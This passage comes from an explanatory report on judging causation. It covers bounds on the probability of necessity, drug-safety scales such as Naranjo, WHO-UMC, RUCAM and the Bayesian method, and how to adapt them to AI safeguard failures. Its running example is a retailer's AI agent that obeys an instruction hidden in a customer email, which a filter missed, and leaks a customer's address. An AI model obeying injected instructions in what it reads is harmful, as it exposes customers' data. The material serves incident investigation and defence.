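With these numbers, the lower bound is (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 0.75. The upper bound is 0.08 / 0.08 = 1.

To replace the range with a single figure, an investigator has to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the filter never causes a leak that would not have happened without it. The probability of necessity is then exactly 0.75. The assumption may be false, even though it sounds safe. For example, a filter could delete a sentence from an honest email, causing the agent to misunderstand the request and reply to the wrong customer.

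Even the range depends on the runs with the filter off being comparable to the runs with it on, an assumption Tian and Pearl call *exogeneity*. Engineers can arrange that in an experiment, but ordinary logs may not satisfy it. Suppose the retailer's logs cover 1,000 emails, half of them handled with the filter off. There were 40 leaks with the filter off and 10 with it on, so the rates are still 8% and 2%. But the engineers often switched the filter off on busy days, which attackers also preferred. A separate experiment shows that there would have been 30 leaks if the filter had been on for all 1,000 emails.

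Ten of those 30 are the leaks that happened with the filter on, so the other 20 must come from the emails that arrived while it was off. Up to 20 of the 40 leaks would therefore have happened even with the filter on, and the lower bound falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Tian and Pearl show that with neither the experiment nor the assumption that the two groups were comparable, the logs would put no limits on the probability of necessity.

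The bounds also depend on knowing the rates exactly, but with only eight leaks in one condition and two in the other, chance alone could produce a gap that large. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 18, so the results are compatible with a filter that does nothing. If the engineers did 1,000 runs each way and got 80 leaks and 20, the interval would be about 2.5 to 6.5, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity would be between about 0.6 and 0.85.

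Courts have often used a simpler rule, treating an exposure as the probable cause of a particular case if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious if the groups are comparable. More than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the risk rises by less.

### Harms that would have happened later

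Epidemiologists would call the 0.75 an *excess fraction*, the share of cases beyond the number expected without the exposure. They have often treated it as the probability that the exposure caused a particular case. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn that the two can differ greatly, because the excess fraction leaves out cases that would have happened later without the exposure.

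Their example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, 6 of them in the last five years. Suppose the radiation made every case appear five years early. Without it, only the last 6 soldiers would have been free of leukaemia at the end of the 20 years, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25. But the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the probability of causation for any one case is 1. Now suppose the radiation caused 6 cases outright and had no effect on the other 18. The excess fraction is still 0.25, but the probability of causation is now 0.25 too. The number of cases is the same in both scenarios, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia.

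A filter that only slows attackers down creates the same problem. If a persistent attacker needs an hour to find wording that passes the filter, a count of leaks at the end of the week may show hardly any benefit, even though every leak happens sooner without the filter. The probability of necessity also excludes this effect if "leak" means "a leak by the end of the week". For a filter that never causes leaks, 0.75 would be the exact probability that it would have prevented the leak within the period, but only a minimum for the probability that its absence contributed to the leak.

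Counting every hastened harm can also mislead. Greenland and Robins imagine a machine gun killing a soldier ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The machine gun certainly caused his death, but it may have shortened his life by only ten seconds. An hour's delay matters to the retailer if an employee could have used it to block the attacker, but otherwise matters very little. An investigator should therefore say what period the figures cover and whether anyone could have used a delay.

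### Choosing the comparison

"If the safeguard had worked" can mean several things. An investigator might compare what happened to what would have happened with the same filter working as specified, a better filter that the retailer could have bought, or an ideal filter that stops everything.

Suppose leaks occur in 8 of 100 runs with no filter, 2 of 100 with the retailer's filter working as specified, 1 of 100 with the better filter, and none with the ideal one. The table gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity for two incidents, treating the rates as known.

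| Comparison | The filter was off | The filter was on, worked as specified and missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same filter, as specified | 0.75 | 0 |
| A better filter that was available | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| An ideal filter | 1 | 1 |

Comparing a leak with an ideal filter always gives 1, whatever filter the retailer had. Comparing it with the filter's specification tests whether the retailer ran its filter properly. In the right-hand column, this comparison gives 0 because the filter was already doing what its maker had promised. The filter may still be at fault, since the maker may have promised too little. Comparing the leak with a better filter tests the retailer's choice of product, but this is fair only if the better filter was on sale at the time at a price the retailer could reasonably have paid.

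Monotonicity is also harder to defend when comparing two filters than when comparing a filter with nothing, because a better filter may miss emails that the old one caught, as Anthropic's strengthened classifier sometimes did. Without monotonicity, 0.5 remains only a lower bound. An investigator who wants to consider all the versions together can use *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022), which extends the bounds to causes with more than two possible values.

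The choice of comparison can matter more than the data. In the right-hand column, the same leak from the same filter gives 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the comparison. An investigator should choose the comparison before calculating anything and state it with the result, as in "at least 0.5, compared with the other filter then on sale".

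## How drug-safety assessors judge a single case

To put bounds on the probability of necessity, an investigator has to know how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. Drug-safety assessors often have much less information, perhaps a page of notes on one patient. In *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) sort the assessors' methods into expert judgement, algorithms and probabilistic methods. With an algorithm, the assessor answers fixed questions, and the answers determine the verdict, often through a points score. With a probabilistic method, the assessor estimates how likely the evidence would be if the drug were the cause and if it were not, and calculates a probability from those estimates. Expert judgement is the most common, and no method is universally accepted.

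*A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues, 1986) describes a case that shows how the methods differ. A 17-month-old boy who attended day care caught a cold in December. On the third day he had a fever and infections in both ears, and his paediatrician prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin. Over the next 24 hours he had three watery bowel movements. The diarrhoea lasted through the ten-day course, stopped within two days after it ended, and did not return. The cause may have been the amoxicillin, the virus behind the cold, or an unrelated stomach infection.

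### Five kinds of evidence

Most methods use the same few kinds of evidence. Each kind supports the drug as the cause only if such evidence is more likely when the drug caused the event than when something else did.

Timing can rule a drug out, because amoxicillin could not have caused diarrhoea that began before the first dose. It is much weaker evidence that a drug was the cause. The boy's diarrhoea began within a day of his first dose, but he had caught a virus a few days earlier, and the virus could have upset his stomach at about the same time. Timing is more informative when a drug acts after a characteristic delay that the other possible causes don't share.

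Stopping the drug, known as dechallenge, is informative if the problem would otherwise have continued. The boy recovered soon after his last dose, but diarrhoea that has lasted ten days may be about to end anyway. Dechallenge is also weaker evidence if the patient started another treatment at the same time, and it is uninformative when the damage is permanent.

Rechallenge, giving the drug again, is usually the strongest evidence, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. If the boy took amoxicillin again in the summer for an infected cut and had diarrhoea within a day, his December cold could not explain the second episode. Even when a deliberate test is too risky, a patient may take the drug again by accident or for a later illness. A record of what happened on an earlier course can be nearly as useful.

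Both tests are reversed when a reaction comes from stopping a drug. For example, a patient might become agitated after giving up a sedative. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) treat restarting the drug as the dechallenge and stopping it again as the rechallenge. This is the closest their method comes to assessing harm caused by the absence of something.

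Finding no alternative cause is good evidence that the drug was responsible only if somebody looked properly. According to LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, assessors should also avoid confusing an alternative cause with a risk factor. Day care made the boy more likely to catch a stomach infection, but it could not have given him diarrhoea by itself.

The remaining kind of evidence is dose-response. If a reaction gets worse when the dose goes up and eases when it comes down, the drug is more likely to be the cause. The absence of this pattern is weaker evidence against the drug being the cause, since some reactions depend mostly on the patient's susceptibility and can occur at ordinary doses.

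### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo and colleagues, who worked mainly in Toronto, wanted a method that doctors could use quickly. Few people used the earlier sets of rules in routine practice, perhaps because the rules were too detailed and took too long to apply. The Toronto scale has ten questions. The table shows the points for each answer and how the boy's case scores.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | The boy's case |
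|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have earlier reports firmly established this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, diarrhoea is a well-documented effect of amoxicillin: +1 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Yes, within a day: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, within two days: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Nobody tried: 0 |
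| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | 0 | Yes, a virus: −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No test: 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | The dose never changed: 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Not recorded: 0 |
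| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No test or examination recorded: 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **+3** |

Totals range from −4 to +13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The boy's reaction is therefore rated "possible".

Question 5 has the most influence on his score. If the paediatrician had investigated and ruled out every infection, the answer would score +2 instead of −1, raising the total from 3 to 6, which is "probable". It also requires the most judgement, and Naranjo and colleagues found that their assessors disagreed on it more than on any other question.

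The verdict could also change under the LiverTox instructions, which allow an assessor to answer yes to question 4 without any rechallenge if the link between drug and reaction is well known and giving the drug again would be unethical or clinically impossible. For the boy, this would add 2 points and make his reaction "probable" without any new information about him. It would also count the drug's known link to the reaction twice, since question 1 already covers it.

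The scoring pushes most cases towards the middle categories. If a patient reacts to a drug for the first time, at a constant dose, and the doctor does no rechallenge, placebo test or blood test, the case can score at most 7, from questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. It therefore cannot be "definite", however clear it seems. If the assessor knows only that the event began after the first dose, the case scores 2. Finding another possible cause reduces the score to 1, which is still "possible".

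Naranjo and colleagues recommended using the score rather than the category, because nobody had shown that reactions fall into four distinct groups. When a patient takes several drugs, the assessor scores each one separately and treats the drug with the highest score as the most likely cause. LiverTox adds that the assessor should consider whether the drugs interacted.

Naranjo and colleagues used a definition of an adverse reaction that excluded "therapeutic failures", so they did not design the scale for medicines that fail to work.

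### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's system, usually called WHO-UMC, has no points. The assessor reads the case and chooses the category whose criteria it reasonably meets. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, lists six categories. Four of them express how likely it is that the drug was the cause:

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | After the patient stops the drug | Further criteria |
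|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | The response makes pharmacological or pathological sense | The event is a specific, objective disorder or a recognised drug effect; rechallenge is satisfactory, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | The response is clinically reasonable | Rechallenge is not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
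| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide a plausible explanation | No criterion | None |

The boy's case is "possible" because a virus could also explain his diarrhoea. The assessor could call it "probable" only if they thought a virus was unlikely.

A case moves from "probable" to "certain" only if other explanations are impossible, not just unlikely, and the event itself is distinctive. A successful rechallenge is not enough on its own. Diarrhoea has so many causes that it would probably not count as distinctive even if it came back every time the boy took amoxicillin. Rechallenge is not always necessary either, so a distinctive reaction with no other explanation can be "certain" after a single exposure.

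The other two categories are for cases that the assessor can't judge yet or will never be able to judge. "Conditional" means that the assessor needs more data or is still examining new data. "Unassessable" means that the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it or check it. Suppose the boy's mother had reported only that her son had diarrhoea and had been taking an antibiotic. The case would be conditional if the assessor could phone her for the dates, and unassessable if she had left no name or number.

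Neither category means that the drug is unlikely to be the cause, and an unassessable reaction may well be due to the drug. The Naranjo scale has no equivalent, because an assessor scores missing information as 0 and still arrives at a total. A report that contains only the order of events is therefore rated "possible", the same category as a thoroughly investigated case in which the drug and a virus are both good explanations. The WHO-UMC system is better in this respect, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre intends assessors to consider the quality of the documentation.

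The assessor has to decide what counts as "reasonable" or "plausible" under the WHO-UMC criteria, so Hammad and colleagues class the system as a form of expert judgement. According to Zaki, it also relies less on earlier knowledge of the reaction than the Naranjo scale does. That should help with new drugs, since a reaction that nobody has described before can still reach the highest category if the case is clear enough.

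### The Liverpool tool

Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) describe a replacement for the Naranjo scale in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. They had found several faults in the scale while using it to study children who went into hospital with suspected drug reactions.

Some questions did not suit the cases, so the assessors kept answering "don't know", which kept the scores low. For example, one question asks about the response to a placebo, which doctors rarely give outside a trial. Question 5 was hard to answer "no" because another cause is nearly always conceivable. Some cases that every investigator considered definite did not reach 9 points, such as that of a child who repeatedly developed a fever and a low white-cell count after courses of chemotherapy. Naranjo's question 9 gives only 1 point for that history.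 Gallagher and colleagues also objected that nobody had justified the points or the cut-offs.

Their tool is a flowchart in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in a rating of "unlikely", "possible", "probable" or "definite". They kept the question about earlier reports and dropped the one about placebos. They combined the questions about rechallenge and dose-response, since raising the dose is a milder version of giving the drug again. They also added a question about lasting damage, so that a case would not get a lower rating just because the patient could not recover.

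In the Liverpool tool, question 5 became a question about how likely another cause is. An assessor who answers "unsure" then has to look for further evidence of a drug reaction. An earlier reaction to the same drug now has the same weight as a positive rechallenge. If the boy had also had diarrhoea during a previous course of amoxicillin, his Naranjo score would rise only from 3 to 4 and his reaction would still be "possible", but with the Liverpool tool the earlier episode could help make the reaction "definite".

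Seven assessors used both methods on 40 new cases, which produced 280 verdicts for each method:

| Verdict | Naranjo | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely or doubtful | 1 | 0 |
| Possible | 90 | 66 |
| Probable | 185 | 81 |
| Definite | 4 | 133 |

The Liverpool tool assigns the top category more often. That doesn't show that its verdicts are more accurate, because nobody knew the true causes. The study also included many children with cancer who had repeated courses of chemotherapy, and an earlier reaction would count most for these patients.

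Gallagher and colleagues argue that a flowchart should work in more settings than a points scale, because points need testing in a setting like the one where people will use them, whereas a sound yes-or-no question should remain sound elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because a flowchart's designers still decide how much each answer matters when they choose where the paths lead. For example, Gallagher and colleagues had to redesign their first version after it labelled 119 of 140 assessments "definite", because some paths led to that label without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction.

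### RUCAM, a scale for one kind of harm

The Naranjo scale covers every kind of reaction, so its questions have to be general. Question 2, for example, is only whether the event came after the drug, however long the delay. LiverTox describes this generality as a serious weakness for liver injury. The scale has no specific criteria for how soon the injury should appear, how fast the patient should recover or which other diseases a doctor should exclude. It does give a point for toxic drug levels, but this seldom helps because most of these injuries occur at normal doses.

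Specialists in liver injury have their own scale, the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM). The French drug company Roussel Uclaf began organising expert meetings on the subject in 1985, and the method appeared in 1993. Its developers tested it on patients who had reacted again when they took the same drug, because the cause was reasonably clear in those patients. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* (Danan and Teschke, 2015) gives an updated version.

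The assessor first identifies the type of liver injury. Damage to liver cells mainly raises the enzyme ALT in the blood, while blocked bile flow mainly raises the enzyme ALP. Under the rule in *Treatment of Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, the assessor divides ALT by ALP, with each expressed as a multiple of its upper limit of normal. A ratio of 5 or more means cell damage, 2 or less means blocked bile flow, and anything between is mixed. RUCAM has one set of points for cell damage and another for the other two types, which take longer to heal. For cell damage, ALT must fall by half within 30 days of stopping the drug to earn any points. For the other types, the assessor allows 180 days for ALP to fall.

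*Tislelizumab-induced immune-mediated hepatotoxicity combined with two episodes of hepatitis B virus reactivation* (Li and Peng, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with lung cancer who received tislelizumab, a drug that stimulates the immune system against tumours, together with two chemotherapy drugs. Three weeks later his ALT was 578, against an upper limit of 50, and his ALP was normal. The ratio was about 17, which indicates cell damage. Tests also showed that his old hepatitis B infection had become active again. His doctors cancelled the next dose of tislelizumab, changed his antiviral drug and, two weeks later, started steroids. Li and Peng scored the liver injury as follows.

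| RUCAM item | Range of points | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the injury | +1 to +2 | 21 days, within the expected 5 to 90: +2 |
| Fall in ALT after stopping the drug | −2 to +3 | More than half within 30 days: +2 |
| Risk factors (age and alcohol) | 0 to +2 | Aged over 55, no alcohol: +1 |
| Other drugs | −3 to 0 | Timing judged not to fit: 0 |
| Search for other causes | −3 to +2 | Five of the seven main causes ruled out: 0 |
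| Known liver toxicity of the drug | 0 to +2 | Listed on the label: +2 |
| Accidental re-exposure | −2 to +3 | None: 0 |
| **Total** | | **+7** |

On this scale, 0 or less means "excluded", 1 to 2 "unlikely", 3 to 5 "possible", 6 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "highly probable". The drug was therefore rated a "probable" cause of the injury.

RUCAM's search for other causes is much stricter than Naranjo's question 5. Danan and Teschke list twelve causes to investigate, seven of them in the main group. Ruling out all twelve adds 2 points, but an assessor who has ruled out fewer than five of the main group subtracts 2. On the Naranjo scale, an incomplete investigation scores 0. RUCAM therefore gives doctors a reason to do the tests, but it also counts missing tests as evidence that the drug was not the cause.

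The example also shows that assessors need judgement even when the rules are detailed. Li and Peng thought the virus had contributed to the injury, but they did not score it as a highly probable alternative, because the liver remained inflamed after the virus became undetectable. An assessor who disagreed would have entered −3 on that line, and the total would have fallen to 4, or "possible". The 2 points for the fall in ALT are also open to doubt, because the patient was taking new antiviral drugs and steroids by then. For this reason, Li and Peng gave no points for dechallenge when they used the Naranjo scale to assess whether tislelizumab had reactivated the virus. The total for that assessment was 3, or "possible".

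### The Bayesian method

A points scale doesn't give the probability that the drug caused the reaction. Lane and colleagues proposed calculating that probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Although Naranjo was one of the five authors, their paper describes the scoring rules of existing scales, including the Toronto one, as arbitrary.

Drug-safety assessors count a drug as the cause of an event if the event would not have happened "as and when it did" without the drug. This but-for test includes harms that the drug only hastened.

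The calculation uses odds. If a drug is four times as likely to be the cause as not, the odds are 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. The assessor starts with the odds for a typical patient and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the drug was the cause, divided by its probability if the drug was not:

final odds = prior odds × history × timing × characteristics × dechallenge × rechallenge

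For the boy, the prior odds came from data on children's diarrhoea. In a Montreal study, about 10% of more than 1,300 children who took amoxicillin had diarrhoea within a week. Lane and colleagues also needed the rate for similar children who did not take it, which nobody had measured. Children of that age have roughly one bout a year without any drug, or 1.9% in a given week, and a viral infection would raise that figure somewhat. In the same study, 2.5% of children on a different antibiotic had diarrhoea, and that antibiotic may have caused some of it. They settled on 2%. The amoxicillin was therefore responsible for 8 of every 10 cases among children who took it, which gives:

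prior odds = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 4

The 8 in 10 is an excess fraction, so it misses any diarrhoea that the drug merely hastened.

The rest of the evidence concerns this particular boy. Day care and the time of year both made an ordinary stomach infection more likely, so his history reduced the odds that amoxicillin was responsible. For the timing, the paediatrician among the authors estimated that 33% of cases caused by amoxicillin would begin on the first day. If amoxicillin was not responsible, the paediatrician gave a 75% chance that the cold virus was the cause and a 25% chance that an unrelated infection was. The estimated chance of a first-day start was 33% with the cold virus and 14% with an unrelated infection, so the overall chance of a first-day start if amoxicillin was not responsible was about 28%.

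| Evidence | Probability if amoxicillin was the cause | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | | | 4.0 |
| History: day care, in December | | | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Timing: began within a day | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Characteristics: lasted the whole course | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 5.53 |
| Dechallenge: over within two days | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 8.85 |
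| Rechallenge: not done | | | 1 | 8.85 |

Odds of 8.85 are a probability of about 0.90.

Each probability takes account of the evidence in the rows above it. For example, the 0.41 in the dechallenge row is the chance that an ordinary bout would end within those two days, given that it had already lasted so long. Otherwise, an assessor could count the same information twice.

Under both the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC categories, this reaction is only "possible". That doesn't strictly contradict the Bayesian result, because "possible" has no agreed probability, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe amoxicillin again would probably take it to mean much less than 90%. The Naranjo scale deducts a point because a virus could have caused the boy's diarrhoea. The Bayesian calculation instead accounts for how often viruses do so, and in a typical child on amoxicillin they are a much less common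 cause than the drug.

The strongest evidence from the boy's own illness was how long the diarrhoea lasted. The Naranjo scale has no question about duration, and Lane and colleagues admit they had overlooked its importance when they first discussed the case informally. Timing, worth 2 points on the Naranjo scale, hardly changed the odds. A Bayesian calculation also doesn't limit how much one finding can count, whereas the Naranjo scale gives an event that merely began after the first dose as many points as one that returned on rechallenge.

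If the boy had taken the other antibiotic in the Montreal study, which had the 2.5% rate, the prior odds would have been (0.025 − 0.02) / 0.02, or 0.25. If the rest of the evidence had the same weight, the final odds would have been about 0.55, a probability of 36%, so the drug would probably not have been the cause. His Naranjo score would still have been 3 if the reaction was equally well documented.

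### Why few assessors calculate probabilities

The calculation takes more work than filling in a form. Lane and colleagues had to find two rates for the prior odds and estimate several distributions, such as how long diarrhoea lasts with each kind of cause. Much of this came from one paediatrician's experience. They accept that the method, as presented, was unsuitable for processing many reports quickly, and recommend it for cases in which the answer really matters.

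Many assessors are also uncomfortable putting numbers on things that nobody has measured. Lane and colleagues reply that a probability can describe a person's degree of belief. They use the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition, in which your probability for a statement is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone who gave a 25% chance that a reaction would return within a day, and also a 25% chance that it would not, would sell the two tickets for 50 cents in total and have to pay out $1. Following the rules of probability prevents this kind of inconsistency, which is easy to miss in an unstructured judgement.

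Consistent estimates can still be wrong, so Lane and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with different values for any estimate in doubt. If 4% of children would have had diarrhoea without amoxicillin, rather than 2%, the prior odds fall from 4 to 1.5 and the final probability from 90% to about 77%. Amoxicillin is still the most likely cause, so a doctor might not need a better figure, but a court that required 80% certainty would need one.

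Lane and colleagues judged their method against six criteria and concluded that it met five in principle. It did not meet the sixth, repeatability, because they had no standard way to decide which probabilities an assessor should estimate. Gogtay (2016) reports in *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* that Bayesian methods are more credible than the alternatives but less accepted, because they are so rigorous.

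Software can do some of this work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a regional drug-safety centre that routinely uses a Bayesian network, a model in which experts specify in advance how different kinds of evidence relate to one another. The centre cut assessment time from days to hours, and the results largely matched expert judgement. Because experts also designed the network, this agreement is stronger evidence that the network reproduces their reasoning than that their reasoning is correct.

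## Rewriting the questions for safeguards

Searches of the medical and computer-science literature found no published causality scale for harm from AI. Most work with a similar title is instead about using AI to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is about tuning language models for that task, and *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* is a plan for reviewing such tools. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), there is no standard method for assessing the root causes of AI incidents.

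Doctors who write about harm from chatbots therefore state their conclusions about its cause in ordinary prose. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions that developed during heavy chatbot use, found no reported case that established AI as the cause. Most of the reports included no structured psychiatric assessment, and it was often unclear whether the person had already been ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was "one of several interacting factors" but not the primary cause. A drug-safety assessor using the WHO-UMC criteria would have to assign that conclusion a category, probably "possible", because the drugs the patient took could also explain the psychosis.

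Existing forms for AI incidents record the kind of cause but don't grade how likely it is. Sidhu and colleagues offer a template report with tick-boxes for causes such as a data issue, a model issue or the deployment context. The reporter describes any relevant safeguards in a separate field. An investigator could describe the retailer's filter there without judging whether its failure caused the leak.

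*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes case reviews for clinical AI, modelled on the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers record what triggered the failure, how the system produced the risk, how it affected care and what should change. In one example, an AI tool recommends an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of a blood thinner the patient already takes. The corrective actions include an automatic check for drug interactions. The reviewers have in effect identified a missing safeguard, but they don't have to estimate the probability that it would have prevented the harm.

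The "known" and "potential" labels that Pittaras and McGregor attach to technical causes come closest to a scale. "Known" means nearly certain, and "potential" means an above-average degree of certainty. Annotators choose between them by weighing everything they have read rather than by answering fixed questions.

### The Naranjo questions, one by one

An investigator who wants fixed questions could start with the Naranjo scale, though it doesn't suit even every drug. *Tislelizumab-induced hyperosmolar diabetic ketoacidosis complicated with rhabdomyolysis in hepatocellular carcinoma patients* notes that reactions to immunotherapy can appear after long delays, and that data are lacking on what happens when patients take the drug again. It proposes a dedicated scale based on Naranjo's. The scale needs bigger changes for safeguards, because the suspected cause is something that didn't happen.

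| Naranjo question | Version for a safeguard | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports of the reaction | Does this safeguard have a known weakness to this kind of event? | Yes |
| 2. Event began after the drug | Was the safeguard on, and did it see the event in time to act? | Only as a description |
| 3. Improved after stopping the drug | Does the harm stop when investigators add or repair the safeguard? | Reversed |
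| 4. Returned after restarting the drug | Does the harm return when they undo the repair? | Reversed |
| 5. Other possible causes | Would the harm have happened by another route anyway? | No, it needs a new question |
| 6. Reaction to a placebo | Does the harm happen with no safeguard at all? | Reversed |
| 7. Toxic level of the drug | Was the safeguard overloaded or malfunctioning? | Loosely |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose | Does a stricter setting stop the harm? | Reversed |
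| 9. Patient's earlier reactions | Has the safeguard failed like this before at the same company? | Yes |
| 10. Objective evidence | Do logs confirm the harm and what the safeguard did? | Yes |

**Known weaknesses (questions 1 and 9).** Suppose the filter's maker has published a warning that it often misses instructions hidden in ordinary complaints. The warning makes this weakness a more plausible explanation for the leak. But unlike a drug's chemistry, a filter can change, and an update may have removed the weakness, so the investigator has to check that the warning applies to the version that was running.

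The two questions also overlap more than they do for drugs. Naranjo's scale has a separate question about the patient's own history because patients differ. But two retailers that run the same filter with the same settings are like nearly identical patients, so an investigator who gives a point for each question may count one weakness twice.

**Timing (question 2).** A "no" rules out a drug as the cause, but not a safeguard. If the filter was off when the email arrived, its absence may well have caused the leak. The answer helps to identify the kind of failure (switched off, out of reach or missed), so it belongs in the description of the incident and shouldn't affect the score. Timing rules out a safeguard only when it would have acted too late even if it had worked. For example, a monitor that reviews conversations overnight couldn't have prevented a leak at noon.

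**Repairing the safeguard (questions 3 and 4).** When the suspected cause is a missing protection, dechallenge means adding the protection, just as it means restarting the drug for a patient who fell ill after stopping it. The retailer's engineers could send the same email through a better filter to see whether the leak stops, then put the old filter back to see whether the leak returns. They can do this in a test copy of the system with invented customer records, which exposes no one's address and so avoids the ethical problem that makes rechallenge rare in medicine.

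Naranjo's question 3 also accepts improvement after a specific antidote. For the filter, the equivalent would be a rule that blocks the exact email the attacker sent. This rule would be a poor test of a repair, because it would stop that email whatever was wrong with the filter and would probably miss the next one. It would show whether the instruction had another way in, such as a PDF.

**Running without the safeguard (question 6).** If a patient has the same reaction to a placebo, Naranjo's scale deducts a point, because the reaction seems not to require the drug. An investigator who removes the filter and still gets a leak learns much less. Missing an email has the same effect as having no filter, so a leak is the expected result.

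If the leaks stopped, which would be more surprising, the filter may have helped to cause them, perhaps by deleting a sentence that would have made the agent suspicious. Runs without the filter also give an investigator the baseline rate needed to bound the probability of necessity.

**Changing the threshold (question 8).** Many filters give each email a risk score and block those that reach a threshold. Suppose the retailer's filter blocks emails that score 80 or more out of 100. If the malicious email scored 65, a threshold of 60 would have caught it, so the retailer may only need to lower the threshold. If it scored 3, a threshold low enough to catch it would probably also block most honest customers' emails, so the retailer needs a different filter.

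A filter like this will catch any email if its threshold is low enough, so the test means little unless the investigator also records how many honest emails the stricter setting would block. The approval step also has a threshold, the size of transfer that requires approval, but lowering it to zero would have made no difference because no money moved.

**The safeguard's condition (question 7).** A blood test shows how much of a drug was in the body. The nearest equivalent for a safeguard is evidence of its condition during the incident, such as a record that a filter timed out under heavy traffic or that an employee had 400 approvals to get through in one shift. This evidence may be useful more often than a blood test, because computer systems commonly record how busy they are.

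**Logs (question 10).** Logs are good objective evidence of what a safeguard did, although Balendran and colleagues warn that automatic logs can lack context and be hard to interpret. The agent's own explanation of why it sent the address is more like a patient's account than a laboratory test. It also helps to record what should have happened. Mui and colleagues' intake form has a field for the "expected safe output", which can be a refusal or a request for verification.

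**Other causes (question 5).** This question is the hardest to adapt. Evidence for another cause of a drug reaction usually makes the drug a less likely cause. For example, the more likely it is that a virus caused a child's diarrhoea, the less likely it is that the antibiotic did. This doesn't hold for safeguards that fail one after another. The leak required both the filter to miss the email and the agent to obey it, so evidence that the agent obeyed doesn't make the filter's failure any less likely to be a cause. Evidence of an attacker doesn't either, since the filter was there to stop attackers.

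The investigator should still list the other safeguards and the conditions that triggered the incident, because several of them may need attention. But these other factors should lower the score for the filter's role only if they would have led to the leak even after the filter had caught the email. For example, the score should be lower if the attacker had a dozen more emails ready, or if an attachment contained a second copy of the instruction.

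For patients on several drugs, Naranjo advises treating the drug with the highest score as the most likely cause. This advice also fails here, because the filter and the agent could both score highly and both scores could be right.

### What reproducing and removing can show

Balendran and colleagues propose two kinds of experiment for AI systems, which they compare to rechallenge and dechallenge. In a *reproducibility test*, investigators recreate an error to find the exact conditions under which it occurs, then try other settings to look for similar errors. In an *ablation study*, they remove parts of the system one at a time to find the part responsible.

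A reproducibility test on the leak would start with the same email, the same versions of the filter and the agent, and the same settings. If the agent leaks the address again, the engineers can vary one condition at a time, such as the wording of the instruction or its position in the email. The test can show that the leak wasn't a one-off and what it depends on, but it can't show which safeguard was responsible, because both fail together on every run.

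The test also requires good records, including records of how the data was processed and of any other systems that affected the output. Balendran and colleagues note that medical regulators mostly approve "locked" AI systems. Errors in these systems should be easier to reproduce than errors in a commercial agent that its developer updates every few weeks.

Ablation works well for parts that help to produce an output. If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan, and the error disappears when engineers bypass the image-sharpening software, that software is a likely cause. Ablation can be badly misleading for a safeguard that failed, such as a filter, because an investigator who removes it and sees no change might conclude that it was irrelevant. To test whether the filter's failure contributed to the incident, engineers have to replace it with one that works and check whether the outcome changes.

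| Experiment with the email | If the leak stops | If the leak continues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it unchanged | Some condition was different, or the leak was partly chance | The leak is repeatable, but its cause is still open |
| Remove the filter | The filter may have helped to cause the leak | The filter gave no protection against this email |
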